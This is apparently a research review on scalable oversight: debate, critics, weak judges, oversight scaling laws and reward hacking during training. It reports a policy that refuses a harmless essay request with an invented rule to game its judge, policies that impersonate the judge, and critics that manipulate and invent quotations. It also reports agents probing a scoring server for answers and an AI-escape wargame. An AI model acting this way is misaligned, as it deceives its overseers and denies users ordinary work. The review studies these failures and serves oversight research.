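The gap in problem-solving ability between a model and its judge did not predict whether a critic would help the judge. On code, the larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but only the Qwen judge improved greatly with a critic.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did match the results on code and puzzles. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims. For example, if a critic reports that a program fails on a certain input, the judge has to work through the program on that input, not just repeat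 that the critic found a failure.

The researchers measured checking by reviewing samples of the judges' written reasoning, from correct verdicts only. In the successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when it had a critic.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first condition alone might explain the results, since a judge gains little from a critic no better than itself.

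This complicates Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation. Every model in the study was more accurate at checking solutions than at producing them, including the models for which debate failed. That comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because a model that approved every solution would be right about as often as the solver. But even a real advantage in checking doesn't help if the judge has it too, because the critic has to notice errors that the judge misses.

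It is less clear that the successful judges were checking the critic's verdicts, because their scores came within three points of the critic's own. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic probably erred on harder problems, where the judge would have done worse anyway. The researchers still concluded that the judges were likely just "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify it.

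If so, a critic raises a weak judge to about the critic's own level, and an honest critic could give the verdict itself. People want an independent judge mainly in case the critic can't be trusted, but these experiments didn't include a critic that was trying to deceive.

### Changing the judge and dropping the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues also varied the gap between judge and model directly. For code debates written by the 122B Qwen model, they replaced the 35B judge with a copy of the 122B model. Given only the solution, the new judge scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the weaker judge. After a full debate, their scores were almost the same, at 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.14 with the weaker judge to 0.03 with the stronger one.

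Over this range, a wider gap made the critic more useful, as supporters expect, but the experiment doesn't show how far the trend continues. The 4B judge showed no gain with the 35B critic, and the paper includes no test of it with the 122B critic. That test would help show whether a much better critic can make up for a judge that has trouble checking its critiques. The study could also have missed improvements smaller than about 0.03 to 0.05, so critics may have had a small effect even where it found none.

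Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they saw a full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. At least on code, debate's advantage did not come from giving the judge more to read, because adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. For labeling answers, one critique may therefore be enough, and it takes less compute than a full debate.

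This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on the exchange to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. But the critic here wasn't rewarded for winning, and the commenter who questioned macro-F1 called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. Rebuttals might matter more after training. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, letting the policy answer the critic helped with a deliberately weakened judge but not with the standard one.

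### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a formula for how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an attacker and borrowed the Elo system that chess players use to compare strength. If the guard has rating G and the attacker has rating A, the guard wins with probability

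p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, while a player who is 400 points ahead wins ten games for every one it loses.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each of four games, one as guard and one as attacker. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected game ratings to be flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general ratings rose, and level off among models that played perfectly. The slope of the line measures how much general ability helps in that game.

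In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In the debate game, the judge is the guard and the debaters are the attackers. In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a malfunction in a program and the guard looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates.

| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
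|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, attackers stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the whole chain the best chance of success.

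For example, suppose that one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for either side, and that the rules favor the guard by 400 points when both players are equally able. A trusted model has to oversee one that is 400 points more capable. In a single step, the attacker's ability cancels the guard's advantage, and the chance of success is 50%. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the guard is 200 points ahead in each of two games:

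1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58

Three steps would succeed 56% of the time, so two is best. If the gap doubles to 800 points, the best plan takes four steps and succeeds 33% of the time (0.76⁴). Without the guard's built-in advantage, adding an intermediate model lowers the chance of success across 400 points from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

This matters for the hope that each generation of AI can safely align the next because the steps between them are small. In the example, small steps help only if the task favors the overseer, and even then the risks add up. The decline would be slower if guards benefited more from general ability than attackers did, as they seem to in three of the four games.

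Debate's 51.7% is higher than the other games' figures, but a judge would get 50% by flipping a coin, whereas a guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win. The ratings are more informative. The debaters' line is flat, which means that a judge did about equally well against weak and strong debaters. The results therefore show neither the gain that supporters predict nor the loss that skeptics predict.

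The Backdoor Code result is also less alarming than its slopes suggest. More capable attackers won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

Engels and colleagues ran these games in early 2025 with models that were at most 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations from the fitted lines. The attackers were also following instructions to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive its overseers through training might do so more skillfully.

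### Is the opponent doing the work?

A 2026 experiment tested whether debate works for the reason its supporters give. It improved on an experiment in Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal, in which a judge had to identify an image from only a few of its pixels. In the new version, the judge was a small neural network that saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, an agent that could see the whole image named what it showed, then revealed the four squares that would best persuade the judge. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the judge doubt that answer.

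The experimenters trained the judge on randomly chosen squares and then froze it, so it could not adapt to being manipulated. They made the agents stronger by letting them choose squares less randomly, up to perfect play. As the consultant got stronger, its answers became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate on all six sets of images, because it found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, and with perfect play its answers were 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy's.

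Two other results weaken this evidence for debate. First, the experimenters averaged the frozen judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four squares, which amounts to an ensemble of judges who have each seen different random evidence. Debate between equally strong agents never beat this average by more than 2.9 points, although the average involved no arguing and no skillful selection. Second, debate lost its clear advantage over consultancy when the experimenters trained the judge on the squares the agents chose. With a judge that knew the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% on handwritten digits and the best version of debate reached 94.1%.

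The opponent seems to have protected a naive judge from manipulation but revealed little that the judge couldn't learn by averaging. Pfau similarly found that extra critiques helped mainly by making scores less noisy. However, averaging may work unusually well for images, because random squares tend to favor the right answer, while random sentences from a technical report might not. The debaters also couldn't explain anything in words, so the experiment doesn't test whether an argument can help a judge reason through a problem.

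### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Researchers use small models as judges because they are cheap, can judge thousands of debates, and come in many sizes. A small model judging a larger one also reproduces an important part of the problem of overseeing future AI, since the judge can't do the work it has to assess. But people and small models may make mistakes as judges for different reasons.

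*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges directly. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Among AI judges given the same kind of question and no point of view to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could have been chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

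The human result is weaker than it first appears. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing, and their initial 41.3% may partly have been bad luck. Another group, who read debates before discussing them, improved from 52% to 63%, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debates had less room to improve their answers and more room to make them worse.

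Still, the comparison shows that ranking judges on a single scale from weak to strong can mislead, because knowing the answer and weighing an argument are different abilities. Gemma 3 4B knew more about these topics than the people did, yet debate made it worse while the people seem to have improved. Khan and colleagues' human judges also outperformed their AI judges in every format. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. Some of the failures of small judges may therefore be weak evidence about how people would do. For example, when the judges that gained nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments tried to check a critic, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes that a careful person with a calculator would avoid.

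People may also be weak judges mainly because they lack time. A critic that points to the right line of a program would help a hurried programmer a great deal, but it would help a small model much less if the model couldn't understand the line even with unlimited time.

Small models could also make oversight look easier than it will be. Elasky and colleagues always used a judge and a critic from the same developer, which may make the critic's explanations easier for the judge to follow but may also give both models the same blind spots. None of these experiments includes work based on ideas that people can't follow, because people had already worked out the correct answers or written tests to recognize them.

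## Do critiques still help when models are trained to win over the judge?

In the most informative experiment so far, a policy trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Training a critic alongside the policy kept the policy's accuracy from collapsing, at least on mathematics problems. But critics learned to fool the judge too, so the researchers had to restrict what the critics could write. Nobody knows yet whether such restrictions will keep working as models improve.

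### Why training is a harder test

A one-off test shows how well a judge handles the answers a model happens to give. Training changes those answers, so a kind of mistake that was too rare to matter in the test can become common.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that always wins the judge's approval. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 10% of those with ordinary mistakes, so 89% of its verdicts are right. As a rough model of training, let each round multiply the share of each kind of answer by its chance of approval, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%:

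| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 40 | 95% | 47% |
| 60 | 99% | 10% |

At first the policy improves, because training removes ordinary mistakes. After that, only correct answers and the trick phrase remain, and the trick phrase slowly replaces the correct answers because the judge approves it slightly more often. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

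Real judges have flaws of this kind. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems against seven AI judges, some of which accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. To predict which of 14 such tricks the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often the model used each trick before training by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit a trick in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest product.

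A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it in training. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a trick is often the policy's only attempt that earns a reward. That is a bad sign for oversight, since people most want help with hard problems. But the researchers also made exploitation more likely by planting the tricks in the policy's earlier training data, because it almost never used them on its own. The runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation.

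Supporters of debate accept that training can teach models to exploit a judge's flaws. The Google DeepMind team behind the 2026 debate training study suspects this will happen with any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, if the training is strong and nothing prevents it. The team hopes a critic can prevent it.

### The first gains from training debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear benefit from training models to debate. They trained a small Llama model to persuade a version of GPT-4 Turbo in debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training consultants had no effect on it. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained ones, while trained consultants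 mostly repeated themselves.

This result fits supporters' prediction that better debaters will lead to better verdicts, but it gives less support to their explanation that an opponent can refute lies. When the judge read an argument for each answer and neither debater had seen the other's, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hearing both sides. The debaters also defended assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

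### Accuracy with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favor. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. On held-out problems, the judge could solve 66.7% on its own. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

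Without a critic, the policy's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

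A further experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. This hurt the policy's performance on new problems much more when it learned from correct answers than when it learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near that level. The same model played both roles, and the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The plateau matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when it's best to stop training.

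Slower learning may explain part of the plateau. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. So the policy had less chance to discover tricks in the same number of steps. But when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the policy and critic against each other, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of training. This suggests the policy had leveled off and wasn't just taking longer to start hacking.

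This is the best evidence for the supporters' prediction that a critic can keep a weaker, unchanging judge useful while the policy trains against it. Skeptics can answer that competition mathematics problems have clear right answers and that the judge was only about ten points behind the best policy. Kenton and colleagues share the first concern, warning that judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on subjective tasks.

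They also tested whether debate could correct a policy that they had told to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, and in one case it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. It soon learned through training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has learned. The researchers say that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training before models become misaligned.

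### What the 45% measures

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. Their gap runs from the best accuracy without a critic, 72.6%, to the best accuracy of a policy trained on the correct answers, 77.3%. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

If the gap starts from the judge's own 66.7% instead, the figures with and without a critic are

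(74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 0.76

(72.63 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 0.56

Training against the judge alone therefore recovered 56% of the distance, and the critic raised that to 76%. This increase is the same improvement of about two percentage points, expressed as a share of the distance.

The 45% is also less precise than it looks. The researchers did three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and only one on the correct answers. If that last run had peaked one point higher, the share recovered would have been 37%. They also used the correct answers to find each run's peak, which makes the policy without a critic look better than it should, since a real developer would probably have trained it past its peak.

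### When the critic hacks the judge

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words of visible text, with no limit on its private reasoning. Without the word limit, long critiques won over the judge and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default.

Even within the limit, the critic still quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in bold and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained an irrefutable flaw, though it also pointed out steps the policy had skipped. Under the standard instructions, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the policy. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution.

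They compare an ideal critic to a defense attorney, who argues the client's case, guilty or not. Developers would keep only the policy's first answer and discard the debate, so they could tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the policy learned to answer correctly. The word limit is harder to defend because it may prevent a critic from explaining subtle flaws, which are the ones skeptics worry about most.

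Another team saw critics hack the judge in July 2026. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and published results from one random seed. The policy's accuracy rose throughout, ending above that of a policy trained without a critic and below that of one trained on the correct answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In a version where the critic had the last word, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only after the policy could no longer reply.

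The policy could improve while the judge got worse because its reward was relative. Training compared each solution with the average of the policy's eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and the judge's approval rates change like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 90% | 20% |
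| Wrong solutions approved | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 75% | 57.5% |
| Correct solutions' lead over the average | 25 points | 7.5 points |

The later judge is only a little better than a coin flip, but it still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so training favors correct solutions, though more weakly. The policy would stop learning if the critic got the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often.

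Each side can claim part of this result. Supporters got the more accurate answers they hoped for, but they also predicted more accurate verdicts, and the verdicts got worse. Skeptics expected the judge to become less reliable under training, although they worry more about judges approving bad work than rejecting good work. Supporters can reply that a harsh judge is safer than a gullible one. That may be true during training, but the same judge would be nearly useless for deciding whether finished work is safe to use.

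The improvement in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had already largely mastered these problems, which they think led the team to cap the model's reasoning at 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the gain may have come from learning to work within that cap. The team had also put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. When the team used the stronger Qwen model as the judge, the methods ended with similar accuracy, and the judge's rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly.

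### Does the critic need to train?

If training teaches critics to manipulate the judge, a critic that doesn't learn might be safer. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in July 2026 with best-of-n sampling, a cheap substitute for training. A model writes many answers, and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest among n random draws. If N answers are ranked from the judge's least favorite (1) to its favorite (N), the chance of keeping the answer with rank r is

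(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 equally likely answers, the chance of drawing the judge's favorite at least once in ten draws is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, simulates longer training.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and weaker models judged them. The problems covered programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy even as the judge's ratings rose. Adding a critic stopped accuracy from falling. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than letting the model that wrote the solutions think for longer.

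However, choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference to accuracy. Skeptics of the theory behind debate can cite this, because under that theory a critic should become more useful as it gets better at winning. Arcadia's researchers caution that their estimates were too noisy to detect small gains, and that the problems may have been too easy once there was any critic.

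In one of their examples, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic called the formula wrong but found no case where it failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a more persuasive critique, the critic tried a center with two points attached and claimed that the formula gives 6 when the right answer is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does give 6, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict but missed the critic's arithmetic error.

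Unlike the best-of-n result, Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that critics need to train. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n can only select tricks the model already uses, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new ones and carry them from one problem to the next. A critic that never adapts would eventually fall behind the model. If so, supporters are right that the critic has to improve along with the policy, but the DeepMind runs were too preliminary to establish this explanation.

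Critics that don't learn can still be useful for some kinds of training. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes policies that proposed ideas for machine-learning tasks, where testing an idea normally requires an experiment. With the same budget of 10,000 experiments, a smaller policy scored 48.6 on deep-learning tasks when a trained critic supplied some of the rewards, and 33.1 when every reward came from an experiment. A larger policy scored 44.5 with the critic and 41.9 without it. A frozen critic also gave a useful signal when it supplied all the rewards. But these critics scored ideas directly, so there was no separate judge for them to persuade or hack.

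### Better judges

Developers could also try to prevent hacking by improving the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The tasks were ordinary chatbot requests, which have no answer key, so the researchers used the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, then trained policies against those judges.

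Policies hacked every judge that didn't reason, and using larger judges only delayed the hacking. Policies trained against the best reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers found that one of them, a small Llama policy, was gaming the judge. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The strategy still worked on gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

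Skeptics predict that oversight will fail without anyone noticing. This experiment lacked the usual warning sign, because a stronger judge also approved of the outputs. Supporters can reply that anyone who read the outputs would have seen the problem, and that the experiment had no critic to point it out. A critic would only have had to say that the policy had refused a harmless request. This is a good reply for a trick this crude, but a weaker one for tricks that look like competent work.

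Tests before training would not have revealed the difference between the judges. On a measure of agreement with gpt-oss-120b where 100 is perfect, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the smaller reasoning judge used to train the Llama policy scored 85.9.

Stronger judges reduce hacking in some settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these marks that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more capable GPT-OSS-120B.

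Supporters can point to the flat trend, since a steady error rate is much less dangerous than a growing one. But the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, such as marking a criterion as met when the answer covered only part of it. The stronger judge also could not make up for what the criteria left out. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed answers as a whole preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Skeptics would expect the same problem with a critic that raises only the issues someone thought to ask about.

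### Training prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is the theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments, but its guarantees assume that both models learn to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it. The prover broke a claim about a long story into smaller claims, and the estimator gave each a probability. A stronger AI model decided whether the final, simplest claim was true.

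The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% during training, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near one half.

Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory, and they say their results don't refute the theory. The first conclusion is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. Most of their runs used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had eight billion. Runs lasted up to 100 rounds, and the prover was updated only once every five rounds, so it had at most 20 updates. The rewards were also noisy. Skeptics can fairly say that nobody has yet made the protocol work with real models, but supporters can reply that this attempt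 was too limited to test the protocol's incentives.

### Do the fixes converge?

Researchers have so far fixed one kind of hacking and then found another. At Google DeepMind, adding a critic stopped the policy from impersonating the judge, but the critic then won by writing too much. A word limit fixed that, but the critic still used capital letters and quibbled. Policies hacked a judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side, and asking for numbered steps also made the problem worse. Supporters can see this as progress because the policy's accuracy held up despite the critic's remaining tricks. Skeptics expect each fix to last only until models become capable enough to get around it.

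Lyu and colleagues tested a simple version of the question. In each of four runs, they blocked one trick completely, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy exploited a different trick each time, and their method had correctly predicted which trick in three of the four runs. Blocking tricks can work if there are few enough of them. One judge in the study accepted almost none of the 14 tricks, and no policy exploited that judge. But those tricks were mostly short strings with no real answer in them, and there are far more ways to write a misleading argument.

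Their results also suggest how to measure whether fixes converge. The time before a policy exploited a trick was roughly inversely proportional to the trick's starting product. If each fix leaves a next-best trick with half the product of the last, each fix should roughly double the time before the next exploit, but if the next-best trick is nearly as good, the fix adds almost no time. Researchers could track how long each new trick takes to appear after the previous fix, though they would have to keep the amount of training constant and repeat the test with stronger models.

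The July 2026 team suggested penalizing the critic when the policy can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time so that neither has the advantage of the last word. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding a critic for finding a real weakness that the policy then fixes. This gives the critic less reason to condemn everything. But a judge still decides whether the weakness was real, so the critic could learn to win over that judge instead.

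Even an honest critic may have trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it when it persuaded the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when trained only to do that. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. This resembles the skeptics' worry that a critic can recognize a wrong argument but can't convince the judge that it's wrong.

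A judge's own critique can also mislead it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before their verdict with judges that gave the verdict first. Policies trained on verdict-first judgments were generally better, especially when the judge was less capable. A weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it. Changing the order is an easy fix, but the result suggests that more critique isn't always better for a weak judge.

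Researchers found the hacks in these experiments because they had correct answers, stronger judges or time to read the outputs. For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge in place of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues' experiment used that design, and the stronger judge approved of the refusals.

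## Can people with AI help judge research that has no answer key?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without stopping would have taken more than six months. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to read it all. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the people who develop and use Lean, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

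People still had to judge whether the statement the computer had checked was the Riemann hypothesis. This was manageable because the statement is short, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Most alignment research has no such checker, and nobody knows how to turn a claim like "this model isn't scheming" into a formal statement that a computer could verify. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that turning fuzzy concerns into precise questions is now the main bottleneck in the field, because AI is rapidly taking over the technical work. Someone has to decide whether a precise question captures the original concern, and in March 2026 Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace people in that role within 18 months. Supporters of critique-based oversight need AI to at least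 help people make such judgments, but so far they have little evidence that it does.

### A year with little progress

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 without getting very far. He said his team didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which left their techniques with nothing to improve.

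For example, people can usually tell at a glance which of two chatbot replies is friendlier, and an hour of argument is unlikely to bring their verdict closer to the label. Deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion takes thought, but it's hard to find anyone whose answer could serve as the label. If Leike's guess is right, the disappointing year is weak evidence about whether critics can help people judge research, because the tests were the wrong kind. But a skeptic could say that this is the problem, since tasks with reliable labels are rarely the ones where people need a critic.

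In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still described progress on training agents for these tasks as minimal. In October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there was no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Google DeepMind's debate training worked in the meantime, but it used mathematics problems with known answers.

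In response, Leike proposed starting with the parts of alignment research where a number can measure progress. For the rest, he suggested writing a list of criteria, letting agents optimize for it, and refining the list until it was hard to game. He acknowledged that this would get harder once people no longer understood what models were doing. He wrote that researchers would then be trying to improve a score they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

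### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how far AI agents could get when they had a score to improve. They chose the problem of getting a strong model to learn as well from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong, as it would from correct labels. Burns and colleagues had introduced a measure for this problem, called performance gap recovered (PGR).

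The weak model was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the stronger one was a newer Qwen model with four billion. They had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and whether a program worked. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chatbot replies, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. One of these methods trained the stronger model to write critiques that would help the weak model judge. Critique-based oversight therefore scored no higher than 0.23 here, although a model with half a billion parameters is a very weak judge.

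Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

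One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, shows how a stronger model can learn from a teacher that is often wrong. The method first measures which reply the stronger model leans toward before any training. It then estimates how often the weak model errs on examples of that kind, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the stronger model puts an 80% chance on reply A being better, but the weak model picks B, and the weak model is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is

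0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method therefore favors A despite the weak model's label. The stronger model trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses that model's new predictions to correct the labels again.

The agents' best method also worked on the other two tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on math but worsened the results on code. These figures are a better guide than the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions for the chatbot replies as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues point out, effectively turned the test set into a tuning set.

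When the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes this method as the agents' most effective, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But according to the technical report, the method tested was the label-correcting one, which scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do in production. The researchers suspect that Sonnet 4's initial leanings were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because they only had it choose A or B without reasoning first.

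### How the agents gamed the score

On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the stronger model to choose that answer. On the code task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of those groups contained more mistakes. Other agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.

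Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure about.

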